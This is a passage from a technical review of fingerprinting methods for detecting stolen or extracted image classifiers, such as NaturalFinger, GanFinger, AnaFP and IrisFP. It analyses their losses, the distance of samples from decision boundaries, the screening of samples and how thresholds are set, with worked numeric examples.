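Their generator is SAGAN, which Zhang, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Attention Generative Adversarial Networks*, designed to coordinate details in distant parts of a picture. Its discriminator learns to score real pictures at +1 or above and generated pictures at −1 or below, while the generator learns to raise the scores of its own pictures. A high score therefore means "looks real". Yang and Lai turn the score $D$ into a loss with the formula

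$$L_d = \max(0,\; 1 - y \cdot D),$$

and their pseudocode sets $y$ to −1. That gives $\max(0, 1 + D)$, which gets smaller as the score falls. Taken literally, the search would prefer pictures that the discriminator considers fake.

The intended direction must be the opposite. With $y = +1$ the term becomes $\max(0, 1 - D)$, which falls as the picture looks more real and reaches zero at a score of 1. If a step raises the score from 0.2 to 0.6, this version drops from 0.8 to 0.4, while the printed version rises from 1.2 to 1.6. Yang and Lai report that the term makes the pictures more natural, so the −1 is most likely a misprint, or their program uses the reverse sign convention. Song and colleagues print both conventions in one paper, with one training objective under which the discriminator scores generated pictures above real ones and another under which it scores them below. It is worth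 scoring a few real photographs before starting the search, to check which convention the discriminator follows.

Even with the right sign, the term offers limited protection. *StudioGAN* (Kang, Shin and Park, 2022), a large comparison of GANs, cites earlier work which found that discriminators tend to memorise their training pictures and then give other pictures scores that depend little on how realistic they are.

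The loss also has no term that keeps the latent vector near its starting point. Song and colleagues penalise any number in the vector that moves more than a set distance from its random initial value, because they were concerned that the search might otherwise end at the same picture every time. That would be a serious defect for an owner, since a hundred near-identical samples provide hardly more evidence than one, and the matching rate would be close to either 0 or 1. NaturalFinger starts from many different pictures, which should help, but Yang and Lai don't measure how varied the finished samples are.

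### Transformations, batches and settings

Yang and Lai transform each picture before passing it to the classifiers, to keep the search from fitting only the sixteen models in its pool. They took the idea from data augmentation, the practice of randomly shifting, flipping or recolouring training pictures, but they don't say which transformations they used. A faint pattern that separates the models only when every pixel is exactly in place stops working after a small shift, while a feature such as a green wing remains recognisable. The discriminator scores the untransformed picture.

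Every operation from the latent vector to the loss is differentiable, so a standard optimiser can adjust the vector to reduce the loss. Yang and Lai use stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.5, 1,000 steps and a weight $\lambda$ of 0.5 for the discriminator term, and they produce 100 samples. A final screening removes failed images.

Each step runs the picture through all sixteen classifiers and traces the loss back through them, so one picture takes 16,000 such passes. This is feasible for small networks. For a larger pool, Yang and Lai suggest splitting the models into batches and updating the latent vector after each batch, as ordinary training updates a network after each batch of pictures. With 40 derivatives and 40 independent models, batches of four of each would give ten updates per pass through the pool, and the computer would need to hold only eight models in memory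 at a time.

Yang and Lai use batches of models to save computation, but each update then takes account of only a few models and may partly undo the previous one. Each batch should also contain both derivatives and independent models, because a batch of derivatives alone would pull the picture back towards an unambiguous bird, and a following batch of independent models alone would pull it towards an unambiguous frog. UniReFP similarly uses random subsets of independent models, but Geng and colleagues do this to reduce overfitting.

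### How much each addition helps

Yang and Lai call the adversarial label, the transformation and the discriminator term their three "tricks". They tested every combination on the 154 models of FingerBench.

| Adversarial label | Transformation | Discriminator term | ARUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0.79 |
| Yes | No | No | 0.84 |
| No | Yes | No | 0.86 |
| No | No | Yes | 0.80 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.87 |
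| Yes | No | Yes | 0.86 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.86 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.91 |

The paper gives too little attention to the top row, where a plain search over latent vectors, with none of the additions, matches the 0.78 reached by MetaV, the best competing method on the same collection. Much of NaturalFinger's strength thus seems to come from combining a generator with a pool, and the additions account for the further 0.12.

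Used alone, the transformation raises ARUC by 0.07, the adversarial label by 0.05 and the discriminator term by 0.01. The combinations are harder to interpret, because adding the adversarial label to the transformation raises ARUC by only 0.01, but adding it to the transformation and discriminator term together raises it by 0.05. Yang and Lai write that the discriminator term barely improves performance, which is true when it is used alone, but removing it from the full method would lower ARUC from 0.91 to 0.87.

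The additions may reinforce one another. For instance, the discriminator might keep the picture natural enough for the other two to work as intended. The pattern could also be due to chance, which can't be ruled out because the table gives one figure for each combination and no spread over repeated runs. In *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection*, Yang and colleagues ran two other generator-based methods five times each on CIFAR-10, and the AUC had standard deviations of about 0.05 and 0.06. AUC is a different measure and those are different methods, but if NaturalFinger's results vary even half as much, the differences among the middle rows are too small to be meaningful. The rise from 0.79 to 0.91 is more believable, because every row with at least one addition is above the baseline and the full method scores highest.

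### Does the choice of GAN matter?

Yang and Lai also replaced SAGAN with five other GANs from 2017 to 2021 (WGAN-GP, LOGAN, ContraGAN, ICRGAN and ReACGAN), leaving all other settings unchanged. SAGAN achieved the highest ARUC, and the others came close. Since the settings had been chosen for SAGAN, Yang and Lai reasonably suggest that the others might improve with settings chosen for them.

The result is more striking because these generators differ so much in quality. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a common measure of quality, compares the statistics of generated and real pictures as represented by a standard image network; lower is better. For CIFAR-10, Kang and colleagues report 3.5 for ICRGAN, 3.9 for ReACGAN, 6.0 for ContraGAN, 10.4 for SAGAN, 20.5 for LOGAN and 54.0 for WGAN-GP. If Yang and Lai's versions were similar, the worst generator had about 15 times the FID of the best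 but separated the models about equally well.

That condition may not hold, because Yang and Lai don't say which implementations they used, and small differences in software can change the FID a great deal. Kang and colleagues list an FID of 36.8 for WGAN-GP in one comparison and 54.0 in another. FID is also computed on random draws from a generator, whereas a fingerprint consists of about a hundred pictures that remain after filtering and a long optimisation. A poor generator may be enough if it occasionally produces a good picture and the owner is willing to discard the rest.

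The swap also changes the discriminator term, because WGAN-GP trains its discriminator with a different loss, whose scores have no fixed target such as +1. Yang and Lai note that the term needs adjusting for such GANs. The same weight of 0.5 may then have a much stronger or weaker effect. The trial therefore supports only the modest conclusion that the method doesn't depend on SAGAN in particular.

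All six generators are GANs, and speed is one reason to prefer them. A GAN generates an image in one pass, while a diffusion model starts from noise and refines it over many passes. On the same type of graphics card, Kang and colleagues timed generation at 0.008 seconds for one recent GAN and 15.4 seconds for a well-known diffusion model. A 1,000-step search runs the generator 1,000 times, which would take 8 seconds with that GAN and more than four hours with the diffusion model, not counting the time to run the classifiers or compute the gradients.

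### Why an area might outlast a boundary

Yang and Lai claim that samples from decision difference areas are more robust to changes in a stolen model than samples chosen for their closeness to the decision boundary. This is plausible because a sample can lie well inside such an area, far from any boundary. If all derivatives classify a picture in the middle of an area as "bird" and all independent models classify it as "frog", those classifications won't change until some boundary has moved a considerable distance.

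But the area is itself enclosed by decision boundaries. It ends on one side where the derivatives stop classifying samples as "bird", and on the other where the independent models stop classifying them as "frog". A sample near either edge, or in a thin part of the area, is as fragile as any other boundary sample. Samples deeper inside the area are less fragile, but nobody has measured how deep NaturalFinger's samples lie.

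Yang and colleagues derive how much depth a sample needs. If a modification changes no logit by more than $\epsilon$, the leading class can lose at most $\epsilon$ and the runner-up can gain at most $\epsilon$, so the label cannot change if the lead is greater than $2\epsilon$. The derivative in the worked example started with a lead of 0.5, so its label is certain to stay "bird" only if every logit changes by less than 0.25. After one step, the lead was 0.4 and the limit was 0.2.

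Light fine-tuning may well stay within such a limit, but the logits of a distilled copy may differ from the original's by any amount. Yang and colleagues' own method, which sets the lead on purpose, has an AUC of 0.98 for fine-tuned copies, 0.76 for distilled ones and 0.69 when the thief combines pruning with distillation. NaturalFinger includes distilled models in its pool, so it can search for answers that survive distillation instead of relying on a lead alone. This is probably a better reason to expect robustness than the difference between areas and boundaries.

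Adversarial training eliminated the matches on IPGuard's near-boundary samples but only slightly reduced those on NaturalFinger's. NaturalFinger's use of areas rather than points near the boundary does not adequately explain this difference, because MetaV also searches against a pool of models and its matching rate fell to zero too. MetaFinger's samples, which are photographs with added noise, held up about as well as NaturalFinger's.

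Yang and Lai attribute the failures to the kind of input. MetaV's samples are almost empty images with slight noise, and IPGuard's are adversarial examples, which this training targets. On this account, recognisable content that models learn to rely on protects a sample more than its position relative to a boundary does. The four methods differ in too many ways for a comparison of their results to settle the question. A cleaner test, which the ablation does not include, would run the same latent search twice with the same GAN, once against the whole pool and once against the protected model alone, with an image near its boundary as the goal.

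An area could also be an accident of the pool. Sixteen networks have slightly different boundaries, and a flexible search could perhaps find pictures that split them into any two groups of eight, including groups chosen at random. Separating the pool is therefore not evidence of a common inheritance. An owner could easily check this by shuffling the models between the two groups and running the search again. If the search succeeds as often as before, its success with the original groups is only weak evidence of inheritance. Yang and Lai don't report such a control, but their samples also separated copies from mirror models in ten architectures that weren't in the pool, which would be unlikely if the split were accidental.

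## Other generators and how far a sample should lie from the decision boundary

NaturalFinger runs a separate search for each image, which takes 16,000 passes through the classifiers in its pool. An owner can instead train a generator that produces fingerprint samples directly, and each sample then takes a single pass. Some of these generators also need no reference pool, which saves far more time.

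### A generator of small changes

GanFinger's generator $G$ receives a photograph $x$ and returns a small change $G(x)$. The changed photograph $x' = x + G(x)$ is the candidate sample. A discriminator $D$ trains alongside the generator to distinguish changed photographs from untouched ones. Ren and colleagues train the generator to minimise a weighted sum of four terms:

$$L = \eta L_{\mathrm{adv}} + \alpha L_{\mathrm{GAN}} + \beta L_{\mathrm{hinge}} + \gamma L_{\mathrm{conf}}$$

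- The attack term $L_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the protected model's error relative to a chosen wrong label $t$, so it is low when the protected model answers $t$.
- The realism term $L_{\mathrm{GAN}}$ is the average of $\log(1 - D(x'))$, which falls as the discriminator's score for the changed photograph rises.
- The size term $L_{\mathrm{hinge}}$ is the average of $\max(0, \lVert G(x)\rVert - c)$, which is zero as long as the change is no larger than a limit $c$.
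- The pool term $L_{\mathrm{conf}}$ compares the protected model's answers with those of the reference pool.

With $f_v$ for the class probabilities of the protected model, $f_{p_i}$ for those of the $M$ derivatives and $f_{n_j}$ for those of the $N$ independent models, the pool term for one sample is

$$L_{\mathrm{conf}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathrm{KL}\bigl(f_v(x'), f_{p_i}(x')\bigr) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathrm{KL}\bigl(f_v(x'), f_{n_j}(x')\bigr).$$

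The second sum replaces the label that NaturalFinger assigns to independent models. To illustrate the effect, suppose the protected model should label a bird photograph "frog".

| Model | Frog | Bird | Horse | Divergence from the protected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected model | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Derivative | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Independent model A | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.08 |
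| Independent model B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.29 |

As in MetaFinger, both independent models lower the loss, although they disagree with the protected model in different ways.

The divergence has no upper limit, though. If model A's probability for "frog" fell from 0.1 to 0.001 and "bird" rose by the same amount, the divergence would rise from 1.08 to about 4.3, but the model's label would still be "bird". Training can therefore keep lowering the loss on a model that already disagrees, while other independent models still match. The Carlini–Wagner loss in NaturalFinger avoids this because a model no longer affects training once its target label leads by $k$.

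Ren and colleagues tried sixteen combinations of weights and chose 1, 5, 5 and 10, in the order the terms appear in the formula. Averaging their results over the realism and size weights shows how much the balance between the other two terms matters.

| Weight of the attack term | Weight of the pool term | Average ARUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.83 |

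The results are worst when the two weights are equal. This makes sense because many changes that make the protected model misclassify an input do the same to other people's models, and only the pool term discourages those changes. The paper adopts the combination with the highest score, 0.847. The weights were compared on the same library of models used to evaluate the method, so this figure is probably a little too high.

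GanFinger mainly saves work when the owner needs more samples for the same protected model, for instance after a rival has seen the old ones. If the owner retrains the protected model, they must also retrain the derivatives and the generator. GanFinger also can't invent pictures as NaturalFinger does. It makes each sample by changing a photograph, and its score uses the answers to both the original and the changed version.

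### Generators that need no reference pool

*MarginFinger* (2024), by Weixing Liu and Shenghua Zhong, trains a conditional GAN, whose generator produces an image of a requested class. A margin loss, added to the usual GAN training, controls how far the generated images lie from the protected model's decision boundary. The owner has to train the GAN but no other classifiers, and training a large pool of classifiers can take weeks. When Yang and colleagues timed several methods on a ResNet-18 classifier, MarginFinger took 51 minutes and IPGuard took about one minute.

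A margin loss can keep a sample at a chosen distance from the protected model's decision boundary. But without a pool of other models, the owner can't use it to target the parts of that boundary that extracted copies inherit, or to avoid places where independent models happen to give the same label.

The method also depends on how well the GAN learns. Liu and Zhong, in *Misclassification-driven Fingerprinting for DNNs Using Frequency-aware GANs* (2025), argue that MarginFinger does worse on harder tasks because its GAN trains on the owner's data and, when those images are complex and few, doesn't learn enough to control the samples' distance from the decision boundary. Their results only partly fit this explanation, because MarginFinger did worse on traffic signs, which they describe as a simple dataset, than on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of everyday objects.

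Liu and Zhong's newer generator has the easier task of changing ordinary pictures from the owner's dataset until the protected model misclassifies them. It makes these changes in the frequency domain, which describes a picture as a mixture of coarse patterns, such as broad areas of light and shade, and fine ones, such as edges and texture. Part of the generator uses a wavelet transform, a standard way of separating the two. The method builds on the observation that altering these patterns can change a classifier's decision without visibly changing the picture.

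For a clean picture $x$ and a generated change $\epsilon$, they print the generator's loss as

$$L_G = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\log(1 - D(x + \epsilon))\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{CE}(\phi(x), \phi(x + \epsilon))\bigr].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pictures and $\phi$ gives the protected model's class probabilities. The cross-entropy CE is low when the two sets of probabilities agree. Liu and Zhong write that this second term maximises the difference between the two answers, but it needs a minus sign to do so. Suppose the protected model gives a clean picture probabilities of 0.9 for bird and 0.1 for frog. The cross-entropy is 0.33 if the changed picture gets the same probabilities and 2.08 if they are swapped. A generator that minimised the printed loss, which has a plus sign, would therefore keep the label unchanged.

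The discriminator's loss is the usual one,

$$L_D = -\mathbb{E}[\log D(x)] - \mathbb{E}[\log(1 - D(x + \epsilon))],$$

but its score combines two judgements:

$$D(x) = \lambda D_{\mathrm{spec}}(x) + (1 - \lambda) D_{\mathrm{sp}}(x).$$

$D_{\mathrm{sp}}$ scores the image, $D_{\mathrm{spec}}$ scores its frequency spectrum, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two scores. GANs often reproduce fine detail badly, which leaves blur and other traces. A discriminator that also uses the spectrum is more likely to detect these traces, which pushes the generator to avoid them.

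Liu and Zhong justify using a generator on the grounds that a good classifier makes few natural mistakes. This is true of training pictures, but less so of new ones. The CIFAR-10 classifier that Cao and colleagues protect is right on 91 per cent of 10,000 test pictures, which leaves about 900 mistakes, and a fingerprint needs only about a hundred. Godinot and colleagues use natural mistakes without altering them, and Yang and colleagues timed Godinot's method at 20 seconds. A generator is more useful when the classifier makes very few mistakes or the owner repeatedly needs new samples.

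The method needs no pool and far less training to generate images, but it gives up MarginFinger's control over distance from the decision boundary. With the sign corrected, the loss rewards ever larger differences between the two outputs, and only the discriminator limits the change. A sample may therefore lie just across the boundary or deep inside the wrong class. The method also requires independent models to behave differently from the protected model on these images. On the traffic signs they often didn't, and the average AUC was 0.71, compared with 0.98 on Tiny-ImageNet. Liu and Zhong attribute this to classifiers for a simple task having similar boundaries.

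### IPGuard's single distance parameter

The distance matters because a sample has to survive changes to a copy without becoming a picture that every model labels alike. IPGuard was an early attempt to control it, with a single number, $k$. Cao and colleagues start from a picture that the protected model labels $i$, choose another label $j$, and change the pixels of $x$ to minimise

$$\max\bigl(0,\; Z_i(x) - Z_j(x) + k\bigr) + \max\bigl(0,\; \max_{t \neq i,j} Z_t(x) - Z_i(x)\bigr),$$

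where $Z$ stands for the logits. The result is zero when $j$ leads $i$ by at least $k$ and no third class has a higher logit than $i$. Suppose the logits are 5 for bird ($i$), 2 for frog ($j$) and 1 for horse, and $k$ is 1. The expression equals 4, because frog trails bird by 3 and needs to lead by 1. The search could stop at logits of 3 for bird, 4 for frog and 1 for horse. Since it stops as soon as the expression reaches zero, the finished sample has a lead of about $k$ or slightly more.

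As $k$ grows, derivatives and independent models both match more often. The derivatives' matching rates rise faster at first, but the independent models' rates rise faster once $k$ is large. ARUC therefore rises and then falls on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On ImageNet it had not begun to fall at $k = 200$, the largest value tested, so a good value of $k$ for one task may be a poor choice for another.

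Cao and colleagues report IPGuard's results at the value of $k$ that gave the highest ARUC on the models they tested. An owner who has only the protected model can make the samples but can't tune $k$ this way, because tuning requires both models derived from it and independent models. IPGuard therefore saves less of the work of building a pool of such models than it seems to.

IPGuard and NaturalFinger choose the other label in opposite ways. IPGuard got its best results with the label to which the protected model gives the lowest probability for the starting picture, and the paper speculates that the boundary there is more specific to that model. For NaturalFinger, Yang and Lai prefer a nearby label because it is easier to reach. The two choices are compatible because NaturalFinger can use its pool of models to check that the groups disagree, whereas IPGuard has to rely on the boundary being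 unusual.

A single $k$ also does not account for how steeply the logits change around each picture. Where they change slowly, the picture has to move further from its starting point before the new label leads by $k$, so independent models are more likely to change their labels too.

### AnaFP's lower and upper bounds

AnaFP, which Yang and colleagues propose in the paper that compares seven methods, sets the distance separately for each picture. It starts from an anchor $x^a$, a training picture that the protected model labels correctly with a large lead, at least 8 logits in the image experiments. Independent models will probably label such a clear picture correctly too. The Carlini–Wagner attack then finds $\delta^*$, the smallest change that alters the protected model's label. The fingerprint sample lies further along the same line, at

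$$x^\star = x^a + \tau\delta^*.$$

The stretch factor $\tau$ is 1 at the boundary and greater than 1 beyond it. Yang and colleagues derive a range for it:

$$1 + \frac{2\epsilon_{\mathrm{logit}}}{c_g\lVert\delta^*\rVert} \;<\; \tau \;<\; \frac{m_{\min}}{2L_{\mathrm{uniq}}\lVert\delta^*\rVert}$$

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $\lVert\delta^*\rVert$ | Length of the smallest label-changing perturbation | 0.5 |
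| $c_g$ | Gradient norm: how fast the gap between the protected model's two leading logits changes with distance, measured at the boundary | 2 |
| $\epsilon_{\mathrm{logit}}$ | Largest difference between a derivative's logit and the protected model's logit for the same class, at the sample | 0.2 |
| $m_{\min}$ | Smallest lead that any independent model gives the original label, at the anchor | 6 |
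| $L_{\mathrm{uniq}}$ | Lipschitz constant: the fastest rate at which any independent model's logits change with distance, between anchor and sample | 3 |

The lower bound on $\tau$ protects robustness. Suppose the anchor shows a bird, and the protected model's label changes to "frog" at a boundary 0.5 away. Beyond the boundary, the lead of "frog" over "bird" grows by about 2 for each unit of distance. With a logit shift of 0.2, the lead must exceed twice that, or 0.4, so the sample must be more than 0.2 past the boundary. It must therefore be more than 0.7 from the anchor, and $\tau$ must exceed 0.7/0.5 = 1.4.

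The upper bound preserves uniqueness, which requires every independent model to still classify the sample as "bird". The "bird" logit leads by at least 6 at the anchor, but each unit of distance can lower it by 3 and raise a competitor's by 3, so the lead could be gone at a distance of 1. This gives an upper bound of 1/0.5 = 2.

Any factor between 1.4 and 2 therefore works. Yang and colleagues choose the one with the most room on both sides, here 1.7. "Frog" then leads by about 0.7 in the protected model, where 0.4 would be enough, and "bird" still leads by at least 0.9 in every independent model. In practice, the logit shift depends on where the sample lies, and the lower bound changes with $\tau$ as a result, so the program checks 500 evenly spaced factors.

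If modifications can shift the logits by 0.6 instead of 0.2, the lower bound rises to 2.2. This exceeds the upper bound, so no factor works and the owner discards the anchor. Multiplying both bounds by the length of $\delta^*$ gives a simpler condition for a usable anchor:

$$\lVert\delta^*\rVert + \frac{2\epsilon_{\mathrm{logit}}}{c_g} < \frac{m_{\min}}{2L_{\mathrm{uniq}}}$$

The left side is the distance to the boundary plus a safety margin for modifications, and the right side is the distance over which independent models keep their label. In the example, the left side is 0.7, or 1.1 with the larger shift, and the right side is 1 in both cases. A good anchor is therefore close to the protected model's boundary but far from independent models' boundaries.

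The upper bound is stricter than it needs to be because it allows for two logits each changing by the full amount that $L_{\mathrm{uniq}}$ permits. Yang and colleagues define $L_{\mathrm{uniq}}$ by the combined change in all logits (the square root of the summed squares), so two logits can't both change by that much. The 2 in the denominator could therefore be $\sqrt{2}$. This would raise the upper bound in the example to about 2.83, and even the larger shift would leave factors between 2.2 and 2.83 available. An owner with too few usable anchors could gain some this way without making the bound less rigorous.

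The lower bound has the opposite fault. It relies on the approximation that the lead grows linearly beyond the boundary, and it is based only on the new label's lead over the original one. If the new label "frog" leads the original "bird" by 0.7 but leads "horse" by only 0.1, a shift of 0.2 can change the answer to "horse", and the copy no longer matches. Yang and colleagues state as a theorem that every sample within the bounds is robust and unique, but their proof doesn't exclude this case. Checking the new label's lead over every other class, not just the original, would rule it out.

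### What a finite pool does to the guarantee

Three quantities in the bounds are defined over all possible derivatives or independent models, but Yang and colleagues estimate them from six derivatives and six independent models. The bounds therefore hold at most for the models in the pool.

Even that weaker guarantee was too demanding. The protected model's label changes at $\tau = 1$, so if it were one of the independent models, the upper bound could be no higher than 1. An anchor therefore can't be used if an independent model behaves much like the protected model near it. The strict estimate also combines the smallest lead in the pool with the steepest logits, even when these come from different models.

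Yang and colleagues therefore replace the extremes with quantiles. For example, a margin quantile of 0.3 is the margin that about 30 per cent of the independent pool falls below. On CIFAR-10, they varied the quantiles for the margin and the Lipschitz constant together, but always used the largest logit shift in the pool.

| Quantile for lead / Lipschitz constant | Usable samples | AUC |
|---|---|---|
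| 0.1 / 0.9 | 0 | none |
| 0.2 / 0.8 | 0 | none |
| 0.3 / 0.7 | 11 | 0.848 |
| 0.4 / 0.6 | 33 | 0.906 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 56 | 0.957 |
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 103 | 0.959 |
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 228 | 0.951 |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 428 | 0.938 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 1,158 | 0.896 |

The main CIFAR-10 experiments use the medians, so half of the six models in the independent pool have a smaller lead than the formula assumes, and half have steeper logits. These could be different halves, and the bound would then cover none of the models. The program also measures the Lipschitz constant only between the anchor and the boundary, although the sample lies beyond the boundary. At a factor of 1.7, the estimate leaves out about the last 40 per cent of the path from the anchor to the sample.

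The theorem's conditions don't hold for the samples AnaFP uses, so the theorem can't explain AnaFP's good results. The formula still works for ranking anchors and placing samples. The strict settings leave only 11 samples, and a matching rate based on 11 answers is coarse, so the low AUC there doesn't show that strict samples are worse. Drawing 11 samples at random from each of the other rows would separate the effect of sample quality from the effect of sample count. At the loose settings, a shortage of samples can't be the problem, so the fall in AUC to 0.896 must come from poorer samples.

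The results for different anchors confirm the point about quality. Pictures on which the correct label led by less than 2.5 yielded no usable CIFAR-10 samples, those with a lead between 2.5 and 5 yielded three, and those with a larger lead yielded 57.

Yang and colleagues also tested other ways of setting the factor. The worst results came from placing every sample at its lower bound, or every sample at its upper bound, without checking the other bound. Giving all samples the same gap between the top two probabilities did somewhat better. Choosing a factor near either bound and discarding anchors with no valid factor did better still. Discarding those anchors seems to matter more than the exact position within the range. The results are also evidence against a uniform gap like IPGuard's, although this test set the gap in probabilities and IPGuard sets it in logits.

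AnaFP moves photographs along a straight line, so an owner who searches latent vectors can't use its stretch factor. But the reasoning behind the lower bound still applies. The owner can measure how far modifications shift the logits of the pool's models on generated pictures, then set $k$ in the Carlini–Wagner loss to more than twice that shift. Yang and Lai don't specify a value for $k$, and this procedure would base it on a measurement.

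### Placing samples where all the boundaries meet

IPGuard and AnaFP both push a picture across the boundary between two classes. Geng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *IrisFP*, instead place it near a point where the boundaries of all classes meet. At such a point, each of $C$ classes has the probability $1/C$. They give one randomly chosen target class a bonus $b$ and divide the rest evenly:

$$p(\text{target}) = \frac{1}{C} + b, \qquad p(\text{any other class}) = \frac{1 - (1/C + b)}{C - 1}$$

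The paper calls this bonus $\tau$, which is unrelated to AnaFP's stretch factor. The search changes an ordinary picture until the protected model's probabilities are close to this pattern, while penalizing the total size of the pixel changes. For ten classes, the paper uses a bonus of 0.2, so the target class gets a probability of 0.30 and every other class gets about 0.078.

Geng and colleagues argue that this widens the gap between the top two classes without moving the sample deep into the target's region. Whether the gap is wider depends on which sample near a single boundary is used for comparison. If that sample's top two probabilities are 0.30 and 0.28, IrisFP's gap of 0.22 is clearly safer than its gap of 0.02. But a sample near a single boundary can also have probabilities of roughly 0.79 and 0.21, which gives it about the same logit gap as IrisFP, 1.35. Both samples then keep their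 labels under any modification that shifts no logit by more than 0.67. Under larger shifts, the IrisFP sample may be more likely to change label, because any of nine classes can overtake the target instead of one.

Other researchers use the point where decision boundaries meet for tamper tests because labels there are so sensitive. The bonus makes this location usable for an ownership test, and choosing its size involves the same compromise as choosing $k$. Geng and colleagues found that a small bonus left samples too fragile, a large one made them less specific to the protected model, and a moderate one worked best. They lower the bonus as the number of classes grows, to 0.1 for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and 0.05 for the 200 of Tiny-ImageNet.

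Since every class is close to this location, small further changes can also produce almost any label. IrisFP uses this to turn each starting sample into a group of five pictures that look alike but have randomly chosen target labels. An independent model may match one of these labels by chance, but is less likely to match the whole pattern. With about 200 queries in total, 40 groups of five worked better on CIFAR-100 than 10 groups of 20 or 100 groups of two.

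The evidence that a sample's distance from the decision boundary matters by itself is weak. When Geng and colleagues used only the starting samples, without groups, selection of the best fingerprints or individual thresholds, their method had an AUC of 0.691 on CIFAR-10. In the same study, IPGuard had an AUC of 0.675, with a standard deviation of 0.095 over five runs. The full method reached 0.893, so nearly all of its advantage over IPGuard came from the later steps.

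## Screening the samples and setting the decision threshold

A finished search doesn't always produce a usable sample. NaturalFinger stops after 1,000 steps, whether or not every model gives its assigned label. Its loss is an average over the models, so it can be low even if one of them gives the wrong label. Some starting pictures may have no solution close enough for the search to find. GanFinger's generator makes each sample in a single pass and can't correct the ones that turn out badly. IrisFP searches with the protected model alone, so independent models may give the expected answers too.

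Failed samples weaken the test if they stay in the set. Suppose 70 of 100 samples perfectly separate derivatives from independent models, and every model gives the expected answer on the other 30. Derivatives then match on all 100 samples and independent models on 30, so the gap between their match rates is 0.7 instead of 1. The gap is also 0.7 if no suspect model matches on the 30 bad samples.

### Three screening rules

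Yang and Lai transform each finished picture once more and keep it only if all eight derivatives in the pool give the original label and all eight independent models give the adversarial label. If the transformation is random, a picture may pass once by luck, so repeating the check with several transformations would be safer. The rule also becomes harder to meet as the pool grows. If each model gave its assigned label 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, 44 per cent of pictures would pass with 16 models but fewer than 2 per cent with 80.

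Ren and colleagues keep GanFinger samples with a label matching rate above 0.9 on ten derivatives and ten independent models. They don't explain how an independent model counts towards this rate, but presumably it passes if it doesn't give the protected model's label. Only one model may fail if the rate covers all twenty, and none may fail if it applies to each group of ten separately, because nine out of ten is exactly 0.9.

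Geng and colleagues rank their fingerprints instead of setting a pass mark. The matching rate of one IrisFP fingerprint is the share of its five pictures on which a model gives the expected label. They measure this rate on nine derivatives and nine independent models. The ranking uses Cohen's $d$, a standard measure of how far apart two groups are relative to their spread. With $\mu_D$ and $\sigma_D$ for the mean and standard deviation among the derivatives, and $\mu_I$ and $\sigma_I$ for those among the independent models,

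$$d = \frac{\mu_D - \mu_I}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sigma_D^2 + \sigma_I^2\right)}}$$

Suppose that for one fingerprint, the derivatives have a mean matching rate of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the independent models have a mean of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The denominator is the square root of 0.025, or 0.158, so $d$ is 0.6/0.158, about 3.8. Another fingerprint with the same means but standard deviations of 0.3 in both groups has a $d$ of only 2, because its matching rates vary more from model to model.

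The formula fails for some of the best fingerprints. A group of five pictures allows only six matching rates (0, 0.2 and so on up to 1), so all nine derivatives may well match on every picture while all nine independent models match on none. Both standard deviations are then zero, and $d$ is undefined. An implementation should rank such fingerprints first.

Ranking the samples always yields the 40 fingerprints that IrisFP uses, even from a poor batch, so it would be sensible to require a minimum $d$ as well. A pass mark guarantees quality on the models tested but may leave too few samples. When Geng and colleagues applied selection to the starting samples alone, AUC on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.691 to 0.748.

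### Screening on models that the search has already used

Yang and Lai screen the samples with the same sixteen models that guided the search. They keep only the pictures that separate those models perfectly, so the fingerprint's ARUC on those models is 1 by construction, while its ARUC on FingerBench was 0.91.

A pass mainly shows that the optimiser worked, because the search changed the image over 1,000 steps to get these labels from these models. A pass on sixteen fresh models would be strong evidence. If a sample were worthless and each fresh model gave its assigned label half the time, independently of the others, the sample would pass once in 65,536 attempts. Performance can be much worse on models outside the pool, where the average score of Lukas and colleagues' conferrable examples roughly halved.

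GanFinger's validation networks took no part in training the generator, which removes this problem but leaves a smaller one, that some samples pass the screening by chance. A sample on which 80 per cent of all derivatives match has an 11 per cent chance of matching on all ten validation derivatives. If the generator makes 500 such samples, about 54 will match on all ten, although their true rate is 80 per cent. The owner therefore needs a third set of models, used for neither the search nor the screening, to measure the error rates.

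Geng and colleagues use 18 reference models to select the fingerprints and set the thresholds, and a separate set of 240 models to measure the result. The test derivatives include pruned copies, which the reference set lacks. For a ResNet-18 classifier on CIFAR-100, AUC rose from 0.792 with one reference model of each kind to 0.916 with nine and 0.918 with twelve, so a moderate number was enough.

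### Setting the threshold

The owner must also decide which matching rate is high enough to count as a sign of copying. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, describe three ways in which a judge could choose a single threshold:

- The highest matching rate among several independent models. Few copies escape, but an honest model may well exceed the threshold.
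- The lowest matching rate among several extracted copies. Honest models are safer, but a thief needs to alter a copy only a little to fall below the threshold.
- The average of the two.

For conferrable examples on CIFAR-10, these rules gave thresholds of 28, 87 and 57.5 per cent. The 87 per cent threshold comes from copies that Liu and colleagues made by fine-tuning the protected model on its own outputs, which kept the copies very close to the original. In Lukas and colleagues' tests, unseen derivatives matched on 85 per cent of samples on average, so a threshold of 87 per cent would probably miss many real copies.

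IrisFP gives each fingerprint its own threshold:

$$\theta = \frac{\mu_D/\sigma_D + \mu_I/\sigma_I}{1/\sigma_D + 1/\sigma_I}$$

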